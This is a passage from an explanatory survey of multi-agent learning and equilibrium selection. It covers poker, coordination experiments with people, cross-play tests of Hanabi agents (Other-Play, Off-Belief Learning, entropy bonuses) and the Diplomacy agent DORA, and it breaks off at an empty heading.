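In the *Lemonade Stand game*, players simultaneously pick points on a ring, and each wants to be as far as possible from any other player. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) uses this game to show that independently computed equilibrium strategies may not form an equilibrium when combined. The players are evenly spaced at equilibrium, and rotating the whole arrangement gives another equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each compute an equilibrium independently and take a place in it, they are unlikely to be evenly spaced. Each player is a third of the ring from the nearest rival at equilibrium, but only a sixth on average if each player's arrangement has a random rotation. Facebook AI wrote in a post about the same research that a player in a game with more than two players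 can lose even with an exact equilibrium strategy.

### Pluribus, a success at a six-player table

Brown and Sandholm's paper describes Pluribus, a program that succeeded despite this. It plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker. Pluribus learned its basic strategy from scratch by self-play, using a variant of counterfactual regret minimization, the family of methods that includes CFR+. This took eight days on one 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm estimate would cost about $144 to rent. During a match, Pluribus also searches for a better strategy for its current situation, but it does not adapt to its opponents' habits.

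In one experiment, a single copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands with five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate against such players. The standard error was 0.025, so the evidence that Pluribus was winning is fairly good (p = 0.028 on a one-sided test), but the size of its advantage is uncertain. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.015. The first experiment is the better test of whether self-play prepared Pluribus for strangers, because all five of its opponents were strangers.

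Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) describe a smaller success, in which an agent used an exact equilibrium strategy to beat a variety of realistic opponents in a three-player game with hidden information. Self-play and equilibrium play therefore don't always fail in games with more than two players.

A likely explanation is that poker leaves little room for cooperation. The rules forbid collusion, and most players usually fold early, so many hands come down to two people competing for the pot. A player seldom needs the others to follow a shared convention, and profits from their mistakes by playing soundly, much as in two-player poker. In Diplomacy, by contrast, a player without other players' support has trouble taking even one defended province.

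This explanation is plausible, but the Pluribus matches did not test it. Brown and Sandholm conclude only that self-play with search can produce superhuman strategies in some large multiplayer games without a theoretical guarantee. Poker does offer some chances to cooperate. In a tournament, for example, two players may stop betting against each other to improve the odds that one of them eliminates a third. Players had little reason to do this in the matches, since the professionals in the single-copy experiment were paid by individual results, and the copies of Pluribus did not know whom they were facing and could not deliberately collude. The explanation also leaves open how much room for cooperation a game must have before self-play fails. Poker and Diplomacy also differ in their hidden information, their rules and the methods researchers have used to train agents for them, so a better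 test would vary the gains from cooperation within one game and leave the rest unchanged.

### What no-regret learning still guarantees

Outside two-player zero-sum games, counterfactual regret minimization still drives regret per round towards zero and eliminates moves that are always worse than some alternative. But low regret guarantees only a *coarse correlated equilibrium* in these games.

Imagine a complete record of T rounds, showing what the players did together in each one. A referee draws a round from the record at random and tells each player to repeat the move they made in it. The record is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain, on average, by deciding beforehand to ignore the referee and play one fixed strategy instead. If πₜ is the set of strategies in round t, this means that

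(1/T) Σ Vᵢ(πₜ) ≥ (1/T) Σ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ,ₜ)

for every player *i* and every fixed alternative πᵢ′, where both sums run over all the rounds. The amount by which a player's best alternative beats the left-hand side is exactly that player's regret per round. If everyone's regret per round goes to zero, the record therefore comes as close as one likes to meeting the condition.

The condition is coarse because players must decide whether to obey the instruction before hearing it. In a *correlated equilibrium*, players would not gain by disobeying even after hearing it. Garrido-Merchán notes that no-regret self-play reaches only the coarse condition, though people often say it reaches the stricter one.

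A *correlated* equilibrium can depend on coordination that is lost when each player uses their average strategy independently. Suppose the two concert-goers alternate between Bach and Stravinsky, always together. Each averages 2.5, and neither has any regret, since always going to their favourite concert would have averaged only 1.5 against the other's choices. Each friend's average strategy is to go to each concert half the time. If they follow these strategies independently, they miss each other half the time and average only 1.25 each. Unlike the averages in a two-player zero-sum game, these are not close to an equilibrium, because either friend could average 1.5 by always choosing their favourite.

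The guarantee also allows poor results. Suppose the four combinations of left and right occur equally often in the drivers' record. They have collided half the time, yet neither has any regret, because always keeping to one side would also have scored ½. With k conventions, a record can meet the guarantee with an average score of only 1/k, which is what two strangers would average by choosing at random. Learning agents often do better, since a small lead for one convention tends to grow. But the guarantee covers only the players whose moves are in the record, not a newcomer.

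### Theories of which equilibrium players reach

The definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the players will reach, so theorists have looked for other factors that do. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), drew attention to features that a payoff table leaves out. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two of them could not communicate. Any place and time would have worked if both chose it, but many people chose Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such an option a *focal point*, meaning that it stands out and each person can expect the other to see that it does.

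Focal points depend on names, places and shared experience, which an agent trained from scratch lacks. They are also less reliable when the players' interests conflict. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich reported in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008) that even very small differences between the players' payoffs can cause large coordination failures.

David Lewis, whose theory of convention the driving game illustrates, considered precedent an important source of such salience. People who have solved a problem one way expect each other to solve it that way again, which gives each of them a reason to do so. Precedents also build up within a training run, but they don't carry over to other runs.

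Players may also need some way to tell their roles apart. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) considers a crossing where one driver should go and the other should stop. If nothing distinguishes the drivers, a large population settles at half going and half stopping, and half of the pairs that meet fail to coordinate. A traffic light solves the problem by giving the two drivers different signals, and it would work equally well if the meanings of red and green were swapped.

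In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to use a game's payoffs to choose between its equilibria. One equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* over another if it gives every player more. In the stag hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both players to hunt stag. *Risk dominance* favours the equilibrium that is less dangerous to aim for when the other player's choice is uncertain. In a symmetric game with two moves, this is the equilibrium whose move is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to make either one. Hare is risk-dominant in the stag hunt because its expected payoff against such a partner is 2.5, compared with 2 for stag. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, so their theory recommends stag. Neither criterion can choose between left and right in the driving game, or between the two concerts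 in the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky.

Evolutionary models instead predict where a population ends up if its members adjust to one another and sometimes make mistakes. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which successful strategies spread while random changes, or *mutations*, keep occurring. In symmetric games with two moves and two strict equilibria, where each player's move is the only best response to the other's, the long-run outcome is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

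In the stag hunt, for example, if everyone in a population of 100 hunts stag, about a third have to switch to hare by mistake before hare becomes the better choice for the rest. If everyone hunts hare, about two-thirds have to switch by mistake before stag becomes the better choice. When mistakes are rare and independent, 34 simultaneous mistakes are far more likely than 67, so the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare. H. Peyton Young reached a similar result in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) with a model in which people respond to a sample of recent play and occasionally make mistakes.

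These results describe the very long run. Even 34 simultaneous mistakes may take longer to occur than anyone would wait, so a population that starts with stag may in practice never stop hunting it. The outcome also depends on how the mistakes arise. If people make fewer of them while hunting stag, the population may stay with stag instead. Models of imperfect learning do not always select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

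For learning agents, risk dominance is often the more relevant criterion. Garrido-Merchán writes that a known effect of noisy independent learning is to select the risk-dominant equilibrium over the payoff-dominant one. In a symmetric two-move game, self-play from an even random start reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium without needing rare mistakes, because the risk-dominant move is by definition the best response to a partner who chooses each move with equal probability.

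### An experiment with people

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested how people deal with such a choice in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University played a larger version of the stag hunt for money. In each round, every student chose a whole number from 1 to 7, without communicating, and earned in dollars

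0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium for any number, and the equilibrium at 7 paid every student the most.

In Crawford's account, the students' first choices were widely spread and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% of the students had reached 1, the worst equilibrium. The experimenters then removed the charge for choosing a high number. 84% chose 7 at once, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round, which suggests that the students had understood the payments all along. When the experimenters restored the charge, 84% went down to 1 within five rounds.

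The same payments produced a very different result in pairs. When students kept the same partner, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds, but when they changed partners every round, choices showed no clear trend. How confident a student must be in the others explains much of the difference between pairs and large groups. If the others choose either 1 or 7, choosing 7 pays more on average than the certain $0.70 from choosing 1 only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. A student therefore needs to be more than 50% confident in a single partner, but more than 95% confident in each of 15 others who choose independently. Fixed pairs had a further advantage, since a student who chose 7 could hope to influence the partner's next choice.

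The results are evidence against payoff dominance as a general prediction, since it selects 7 for any group size. A program that started self-play with random numbers in a group of 16 would probably also end at 1. About 90% of the time, at least one of the other 15 players would choose 1, so 1 would be the best response from the start.

In a follow-up experiment, also described by Crawford, payments depended on the group's median choice instead of its minimum, and students earned more the closer their own choices were to the median. A single cautious student could no longer drag down everyone else's payments. Within ten rounds, nearly every group of nine settled on an equilibrium set by its first-round median, which varied considerably between groups. Students from two groups with different medians would have been much like agents from separate training runs, each having learned an equilibrium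 that the other had not.

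## Experiments that pair separately trained agents in Hanabi

Two groups of students who had settled on different numbers would probably have coordinated badly if the experimenters had mixed them. Researchers can easily mix trained agents this way, and they have often done so in Hanabi, where a hint can mean almost anything that both partners accept.

### The cross-play matrix

A researcher trains the same program several times, say ten, changing only the random seed, so the runs start from different random strategies and see different deals. Each agent then plays thousands of games with a copy of itself and with every other agent. The average scores go in a grid, where the row shows which agent moves first and the column shows its partner. The average of the diagonal, where each agent plays with its copy, is the self-play score. The average of the other cells is the cross-play score. If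 every run learned compatible conventions, the two averages would be about the same.

The 90 off-diagonal cells in a ten-run cross-play matrix are not independent, because one bad run lowers all 18 cells in its row and column. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the margin of error that accounts for this. Most earlier papers treat the cells as independent, so their margins deserve some caution, although many of the gaps between self-play and cross-play are far too large for this to matter.

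### SAD agents and their private codes

The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi self-play, had the largest gap in the early experiments. An agent in training sometimes makes a random move to explore, and its partner can't tell whether the move was meant as a signal. SAD also shows the partner which move the agent ranked highest, so the two can develop signals more easily.

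Hu and colleagues trained 12 SAD agents, using four network designs with three seeds each, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. Leaving out the worst agent raised the cross-play score only to 3.02.

Hu and colleagues recorded how each agent responded to its partner's moves over 1,000 games of self-play to see what had gone wrong. One SAD agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in its hand. Another took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. If the first agent gives this hint to the second, the second plays a card instead of discarding one, which may lose the team a life. Neither meaning has anything to do with the colour itself, so a new partner could not work it out from the rules.

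The gap between self-play and cross-play scores depends on which agents are paired. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained ten SAD agents with different seeds and found a cross-play score of 14.12. Hu and colleagues also tested one of the original self-play agents, which they had picked for its cross-play performance. Even this agent scored lower with agents that differed only in their seed (20.99) than with itself (23.99). SAD's cross-play score therefore varies with the agents tested, and the mix of network designs may have lowered the score of 2.52.

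### Other-Play and the lever game

Hu and colleagues designed a training method, Other-Play, to stop agents from relying on such codes. They explain it with the *lever game*, in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, and pairs from separate runs average only 0.11 points. These pairs would score 0.9 every time if both agents pulled the lever that pays less, which is the only one they can single out without names or numbers.

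Other-Play finds this lever by using the game's *symmetries*. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the states, moves and observations that leaves the game unchanged. If φ is the relabelling, then

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

for all states s and s′ and every combination of moves a. In words, the relabelled moves lead from one relabelled state to another with the same probability as before. The same must hold for the rewards and for what each player observes. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because it changes a payoff. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues use the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours.

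Where self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), Other-Play maximises

J_OP(π) = average over all φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

which is the average score of one player with a randomly relabelled version of its partner. An agent that always pulls the same 1-point lever now has a partner that pulls each of the nine equally often, so it scores 1/9. An agent that always pulls the 0.9 lever scores 0.9, because no symmetry moves that lever. Hu and colleagues prove that J_OP equals the average score of two players who each apply their own random relabelling. In effect, the agent trains for a meeting with a stranger who has made the same kinds of arbitrary choices differently.

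Other-Play randomly relabels the colours for each player at the start of every training game and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. One player's red may be the other's blue, so a code in which only red hints mean "play your second card" no longer works. In 30 runs of the lever game, Other-Play agents scored 0.9 both in training and when paired with agents from other runs. Self-play agents scored 1 in training but almost always failed to choose the same lever as an agent from another run.

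Training with a large variety of self-play agents wouldn't solve the lever game. As Treutlein and colleagues point out, an agent trained this way would choose at random among the nine 1-point levers. None of its training partners pulls the 0.9 lever, so the agent has no reason to pull it. Solving the game requires both players to prepare for unfamiliar partners.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD and to a version of SAD also trained to predict whether each of its cards is playable, safe to discard, or not yet known to be either.

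| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with prediction task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points without the prediction task and by more than 4 with it. It barely lowered the self-play score, unlike in the lever game. The prediction task alone raised the cross-play score by more than Other-Play alone did, although the task is unrelated to symmetry. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards.

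### Conventions that relabelling leaves in place

A convention that treats every colour alike survives relabelling of the colours, so agents trained with Other-Play can still learn incompatible conventions. One agent trained with SAD and Other-Play used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The agent with the best cross-play score in that group used colour hints mainly to tell its partner to save a card or to supplement a later hint about rank. Such conflicts were rare among agents with the simplest networks, whose cross-play scores were almost perfect, but more strategies appeared as the networks became more complex.

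Treutlein and colleagues show that the problem does not come from imperfect training. In their *two-stage lever game*, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 point for a match and lose 1 for a mismatch, and each player sees the other's first choice before the second round. The players can't coordinate in the first round, so they match half the time. After a match, they can coordinate by both repeating their choice or both switching. After a mismatch, neither rule helps, and they have to choose at random again.

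Both rules earn an average of ½ and are optimal under Other-Play. The first round averages 0, and the second earns 1 in the half of games that began with a match and averages 0 in the rest. If one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail to match in the second round after matching in the first, and their average is −½. If separate runs learn each rule equally often, the average cross-play score is 0, the same as choosing at random in both rounds. Other-Play cannot choose between the rules because a relabelling applies to the whole game, so "repeat" still means "repeat".

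Hu and colleagues gave an informal proof that Other-Play was the best possible method for designers who can agree on a learning method but not on names for the moves. Treutlein and colleagues found that the proof relied on the mistaken assumption that the Other-Play objective has only one maximum. They also made the problem precise by defining a *label-free coordination game*, in which each designer receives a randomly relabelled copy of the same game, trains a full team on it and keeps one member. The agents they keep then play together in the original game. A method is optimal if it produces the highest average score when every designer uses it.

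Under this definition, Other-Play becomes optimal if the designers add a shared rule for breaking ties. Treutlein and colleagues had each designer train up to 32 teams, score them all with the same randomly generated function and keep the team with the highest score. This brought cross-play scores close to the theoretical maximum in two small games. But they consider the solution unsatisfactory, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary function can also agree on an arbitrary convention, which the research problem was supposed to rule out. In one of their games, no tie-breaking rule leads to a sensible strategy, because every optimal strategy requires a particular player to switch levers after a mismatch, although nothing in the early rounds favours either player.

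They therefore propose a stricter test, in which designers may share general ideas for a learning method but not code, parameters or seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, and offer no formal definition. They also suggest that ties of this kind may explain why SAD with Other-Play still lost more than 8 points in cross-play.

Other-Play's gains in Hanabi have also been hard to reproduce in other set-ups. Yu and colleagues added it to SAD and to two simpler methods, with ten seeds each, and cross-play scores fell in all three cases, from 14.12 to 11.35, from 13.55 to 11.93 and from 7.70 to 6.11. The standard errors were about 1 point, so none of these falls is firm evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a gain. Their agents had the same network design and, without Other-Play, scored much higher than the original SAD agents. Other-Play may therefore help most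 where colour codes are the main obstacle.

### Off-Belief Learning

In self-play, a hint acquires a private meaning because the receiver interprets it according to when the partner usually gives it, while the partner gives it according to how the receiver will interpret it. Many codes are stable once both agents follow them. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes this circular dependence by using one strategy to interpret past actions and another to plan future ones.

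The method starts with a fixed strategy π₀, which normally picks moves at random, and trains a new strategy π₁. At each decision, it works as follows:

1. The program estimates the hidden cards as if π₀ had made every past move. A random player would not have chosen a hint for a reason, so if the hint says that a card is green, the agent learns that the card is green and nothing about whether to play it.
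2. It draws a possible hand for the agent from this estimate.
3. It simulates the rest of the game from that position, with everyone now playing π₁, and scores each available move by its result.
4. It adjusts π₁ towards the moves that score best.

In symbols, the value of a move *a* to a player who has seen the history *h* is

Q(a | h) = average over hidden cards, given h and π₀, of [reward for a + value of playing π₁ from then on].

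In the theory, π₁ chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a small positive number that controls how π₁ treats near-ties. Hu and colleagues prove that this determines π₁ completely. At the last move of the game, Q depends only on the rules and on beliefs derived from π₀, so it has a single value. The move before depends on those beliefs and on how π₁ plays the last move, which is already determined, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move. In principle, every training run therefore learns the same strategy, whatever its random seed.

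A small game shows why the method treats the past and the future differently. Alice sees a cat or a dog and has to help Bob guess which it is. She can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can then guess, scoring 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or stop and gain half a point. Self-play agents use the light as a code and score 10 with their copies, but with agents from other runs they score 10 about half the time and −10 the rest.

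In Off-Belief Learning, Bob interprets the light as if a random Alice had switched it, so it gives him no information and he stops. Alice can therefore expect only half a point from using the light. If she removes the barrier, Bob will use what he sees, and they score 10 − 5 = 5. All the first-level agents learned to remove the barrier, and they scored 5 both with their copies and with each other. An agent that learned a best response to a random partner instead ended the game for 1 point, because a random Bob would waste the information.

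The uniqueness proof covers only games in which players take turns. Researchers can order simultaneous moves and hide the earlier ones from later players, but the order they choose may affect the result. A unique strategy also may not be a good one. If the driving game is ordered this way, the second driver assumes that the first chose a side at random, and every run learns to choose a side at random.

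Hanabi players take turns, so the method applies directly. The first-level strategy plays without conventions. It knows both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays, and only the rank of about another 28%, which is often enough, as with a 1 early in the game. The program then repeats the training with this strategy as the new π₀. A second-level agent assumes that its partner hints as a first-level agent would, usually to point out something useful, so it can infer more from a hint than its literal content. Each further level adds one more step of this reasoning, and the resulting conventions come from the choices of the level below instead of from accidents of training.

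Hu and colleagues compared four levels with Other-Play. In the three-player cross-play games, each player came from a different run.

| Method | Two players, self-play | Two players, cross-play | Three players, self-play | Three players, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 23.98 | 17.36 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 20.52 | 20.41 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 22.71 | 22.50 |
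| Off-Belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 23.19 | 22.85 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 23.38 | 23.02 |

In three-player games, Other-Play agents scored 6.62 points less with separately trained partners than with copies of themselves, while agents from the first level of Off-Belief Learning scored only 0.11 less. However, reading hints literally lowered the first-level agents' scores in self-play. They scored 3.46 points less than Other-Play agents in self-play and 3.05 more in cross-play. With two players, they did worse than Other-Play in both. They gave so many hints that the team often ran short of tokens, and late in the game they sometimes used spare lives to play cards they knew nothing about. Later levels recovered most of the loss. By level 4, the three-player agents scored only 0.60 points less than Other-Play agents in self-play and 5.66 more in cross-play.

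The small gaps that remain show that training only approximates the theory. In the cat-and-dog game, runs began to differ at higher levels because some situations came up rarely and each level amplified the errors of the one before.

These scores are only roughly comparable with those from the Other-Play paper. *Off-Belief Learning* describes strict scoring and the earlier paper describes partial scoring, yet both report the same score of 2.52 for SAD.

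### Making ordinary self-play more random

Forkel and colleagues found that a much simpler change can work as well. Many training methods give an agent a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the available moves. If the agent chooses move *a* with probability p(a), its entropy is −Σ p(a) log p(a), which is highest when all the moves are equally likely. A coefficient α scales the bonus. Designers usually keep α small and use the bonus only to encourage exploration.

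The following game shows why a larger bonus can help. Both players receive the number in the table.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Player plays B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player plays C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play learns A or B and scores 2, but agents from separate runs average 0 together if half choose each. With a large enough bonus, training no longer settles on A or B. If a player's partner plays A and B equally often, A and B each earn the player an average of 0 when the partner doesn't play C, while C always earns 1. Agents in every run therefore learn to rank C highest. After training, the designer removes the remaining randomness by making each agent always choose its highest-ranked move, so all the agents play C and score 1 together. In this game, the switch to C happens at a value of α between 1.0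 and 1.2.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of the kind they study has such a threshold. Above it, training leads to the same strategy from any starting point, and that strategy treats symmetrical options alike. The proof assumes exact calculations, continuous adjustment and a strategy table with a separate entry for every move in every situation. An earlier version of the proof also covered the noisy, step-by-step updates that real programs use, but the researchers found a mistake in that part and now call it a conjecture.

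Their Hanabi experiments used independent PPO, a standard method in which each agent learns from the shared score. With the coefficient α at 0.01, two-player agents scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With α at 0.05, the same network scored 24.48 and 24.45. In three-player games, the larger coefficient raised cross-play from 3.57 to 24.28, and a different network reached 24.55. With the smaller coefficient, cross-play scores fell to about 0.3 for four and five players, although self-play scores stayed above 24. Each result rests on only four or five runs, but gains of this size are hard to attribute to chance. For two players, they ran new seeds after choosing the coefficient, so that lucky seeds would not inflate the chosen setting's score.

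These agents still trained only with their own copies, so self-play in Hanabi does not inevitably lead to poor cross-play. Earlier self-play agents did poorly in cross-play partly because of how researchers set up the training. However, the self-play score was slightly higher with the small coefficient, so a designer who looked only at that score would have chosen agents that could barely work with partners they had not trained with.

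The method doesn't work in every game. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where removing the barrier loses 8 points instead of 5, removing it would still earn 10 − 8 = 2 points if Bob guessed correctly, more than the 1 point for ending the game. But above the threshold, Bob is too random to guess reliably, so Alice ends the game. In Yokai, a newer cooperative test game, cross-play scores matched self-play scores only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn to play.

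### What agreement between runs can show

Cross-play is only a first test, and a high score can have several causes. For example, two runs of the same program may score well together because they share details of the code that an independent team would have written differently.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this possibility with Other-Play in Yokai. They made 22 versions of the program by changing details such as the network type, the number of layers and the learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds. They dropped 11 versions that scored too low in self-play. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 when paired (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different versions averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). The code changes therefore made no measurable difference to coordination.

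This supports the usual practice of changing only the seed, but the test covered one game, one coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm. A single team also wrote all the versions, so they may be more alike than programs by separate teams. Dropping the weak versions is reasonable because a designer can see their low self-play scores and would not use them. In Hanabi, by contrast, Hu and colleagues had found that network design did affect how well Other-Play agents coordinated.

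Pairing agents trained with different methods is a harder test than pairing agents trained with the same one. Yu and colleagues trained 30 agents with three methods, tried all 900 pairings and measured how often each new partner would have made the same move as the agent's training partner. This similarity correlated strongly with the score, at between 0.87 and 0.91. Cross-play scores within a method may therefore be high only because the method keeps producing similar partners.

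Most of the Other-Play agents in *Off-Belief Learning* use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. The Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 with one agent that used rank hints but only 4.05 with one that the researchers had steered towards colour hints. Level 4 of Off-Belief Learning did better with the colour-hint agent, averaging 21.78, compared with 14.46 with the rank-hint agent. Neither weakness shows in the cross-play scores within each method, which were 21.77 for Other-Play and 23.76 for level 4.

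The level-4 agents averaged 16.76 with a model trained to imitate human Hanabi players, 7 points less than with other runs of their own method. The Other-Play agents averaged just 8.55 with the same model, so progress in cross-play may partly carry over to human-like partners.

### Learning a group's convention from a few observations

If an agent has to join a group that already has conventions, its designer can give it examples of how the group behaves. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) combines a small number of such examples with self-play. Each example records a situation and the move a group member made in it. The agent still trains with its copies, but it is also rewarded for matching the recorded moves.

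The examples may be far too few to teach the whole game by imitation, because they only have to show which equilibrium the group is playing. The agent can learn the rest through self-play. For example, an agent that sees a few drivers keep left on a straight road can learn through self-play how to handle junctions in a way that is compatible with driving on the left. This assumes that the group is playing an equilibrium.

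Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in three games, none of them Hanabi:

- **Traffic.** Agents on a grid earned points for reaching their goals and lost points for collisions. Separate self-play runs learned to keep left or to keep right. Twenty observations were enough to lead a new agent to the group's side, but not enough for an agent to learn to drive by imitation alone.
- **Language.** A speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and sent a symbol to a listener, who had to go there. Speakers could learn the group's code by imitation alone, since they only had to match each landmark to a symbol. Listeners also had to learn to move around, and imitation alone failed badly for them. With self-play added, a fairly small number of observations worked.
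- **Stag hunt.** Two agents on a grid could gather plants alone or catch a stag together. Ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, so the researchers changed the payoffs to train a group of hunters. In the original game, new agents that saw a moderate number of the hunters' moves often learned to hunt as well, and so scored higher than agents that had trained together without the examples.

In the stag hunt, training with the observations reached a better equilibrium than self-play alone, so the observations did more than help choose between equally good conventions.

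Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove when observations help in a simplified form of learning, in which two players take turns switching to a best response. Training starts from a strategy that plays the observed moves in the situations where they occurred and random moves elsewhere. The proof requires what they call *Markov strategic complements*, which means that if a player's partner follows a convention in more situations, the player's best response must follow it in at least the same situations as before. Driving is an example, since keeping left becomes more attractive as others do it more often.

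If this condition holds and best-response learning always settles down, any starting point that leads to the group's convention without observations still leads there with them. The proof then takes a starting strategy that would have led elsewhere and changes it to the group's moves one situation at a time. One of these changes brings it into the convention's basin of attraction, so observing that situation adds at least one successful starting point. The theorem does not establish how many observations a designer needs or which situations matter most.

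It also doesn't cover the experiments directly. A designer can't set a neural network's move in one situation without affecting others, so Lerer and Peysakhovich rewarded imitation throughout training. In theory, this can create equilibria that the original game lacks. If one driver in a large group has to keep left, everyone else keeping right becomes a stable outcome. Reducing the reward for imitation over time would avoid this, but a constant reward caused no visible problems in the three games. The groups in these experiments consisted of trained agents that had settled on a single convention, and a group of people may be less consistent.

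## Diplomacy agents tested against other agents and against people

Researchers have tested Diplomacy agents against both people and other agents. The two-player variant, France against Austria, serves as a control because it has no third player to ally against. DORA, the agent trained from scratch, played both the full game and this variant.

### How DORA learns to choose its orders

With up to 17 units and an average of 26 legal orders for each, a Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders on a single turn. DORA's training loop narrows this choice and learns from it in four steps:

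1. **Propose.** The proposal network draws 250 sets of orders for each player, and the program keeps the 50 that the network rates as most likely.
2. **Approximate an equilibrium.** The program treats the turn as a small game in which each player picks one of these sets. The payoffs are the value network's estimates of how well each player stands afterwards. The program plays this small game 256 times using *regret matching*, a no-regret method that chooses each option in proportion to its regret so far, ignoring options with negative regret.
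3. **Look for better orders.** The program takes one of the likelier sets, picks a place on the map at random and gives new orders to the player's units next to it. It makes 1,000 such variations and finds the one that scores best against the other players' current strategies. If the gain is large enough, it adds this variation to the list and computes the equilibrium again.
4. **Play and learn.** The program draws each player's orders from the equilibrium, or 10% of the time at random from the list. It then trains the proposal network to predict the equilibrium strategy and the value network to predict the equilibrium's value.

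If σ(a) is the equilibrium probability that the players jointly choose the orders *a*, and s′ₐ is the position those orders lead to, the value of a position *s* changes according to

V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [r + γ Σ σ(a) V(s′ₐ)],

where r is any reward received on that turn, γ discounts later rewards and α sets the size of the step. The target is therefore the average value of the next position, assuming that everyone plays the equilibrium. The final result of a game directly affects only the last positions, and its influence spreads back through earlier ones as training continues. With seven players there are too many combinations to add up, so the program estimates the sum from a sample.

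The third step matters because a good move may be almost impossible to find by chance. In one game, an early version of the agent played France and had an army in Tyrolia that seemed secure. Austria had more than 4 million legal sets of orders, and only two would dislodge the army. Human opponents soon found a way to do it, but the agent's proposal network had missed it. Bakhtin and colleagues found that adding local variations during training raised an agent's Elo rating by 96 points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of games against an otherwise equal opponent. Random variations added only 29 points.

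Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an exact version of the method, with a separate table entry for every position, reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but this guarantee does not extend to seven players.

### France against Austria

Five strong players of the two-player variant, ranked between 1st and 29th on the website webdiplomacy.net, played 26 official games against DORA after unlimited practice games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, or 87% overall, with a standard error of 6 points. France is the harder side and wins only about a third of games between agents of similar strength.

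Some of this success was luck, because a good player has to choose some moves at random. Suppose an agent attacks with probability 60% and defends with probability 40%. Against the move its opponent made, attacking gains 2 and defending loses 3, so the average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. If the agent randomly chose to attack, it was lucky by 2. Bakhtin and colleagues used the value network to estimate this luck on every turn and subtracted it from the result. They had committed to this correction before the official games. It lowered DORA's score to 78% overall and to 66% ± 7% as France, still well above what an equal player would get.

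DORA was nevertheless far from an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat the finished agent, and the best of them won 90.5% of games, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for extra orders during play. An exact equilibrium strategy would have limited any opponent to an average of 50% across the two sides. DORA was still stronger than the best human players, who did not find its weaknesses in practice.

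### SearchBot, an opponent based on human play

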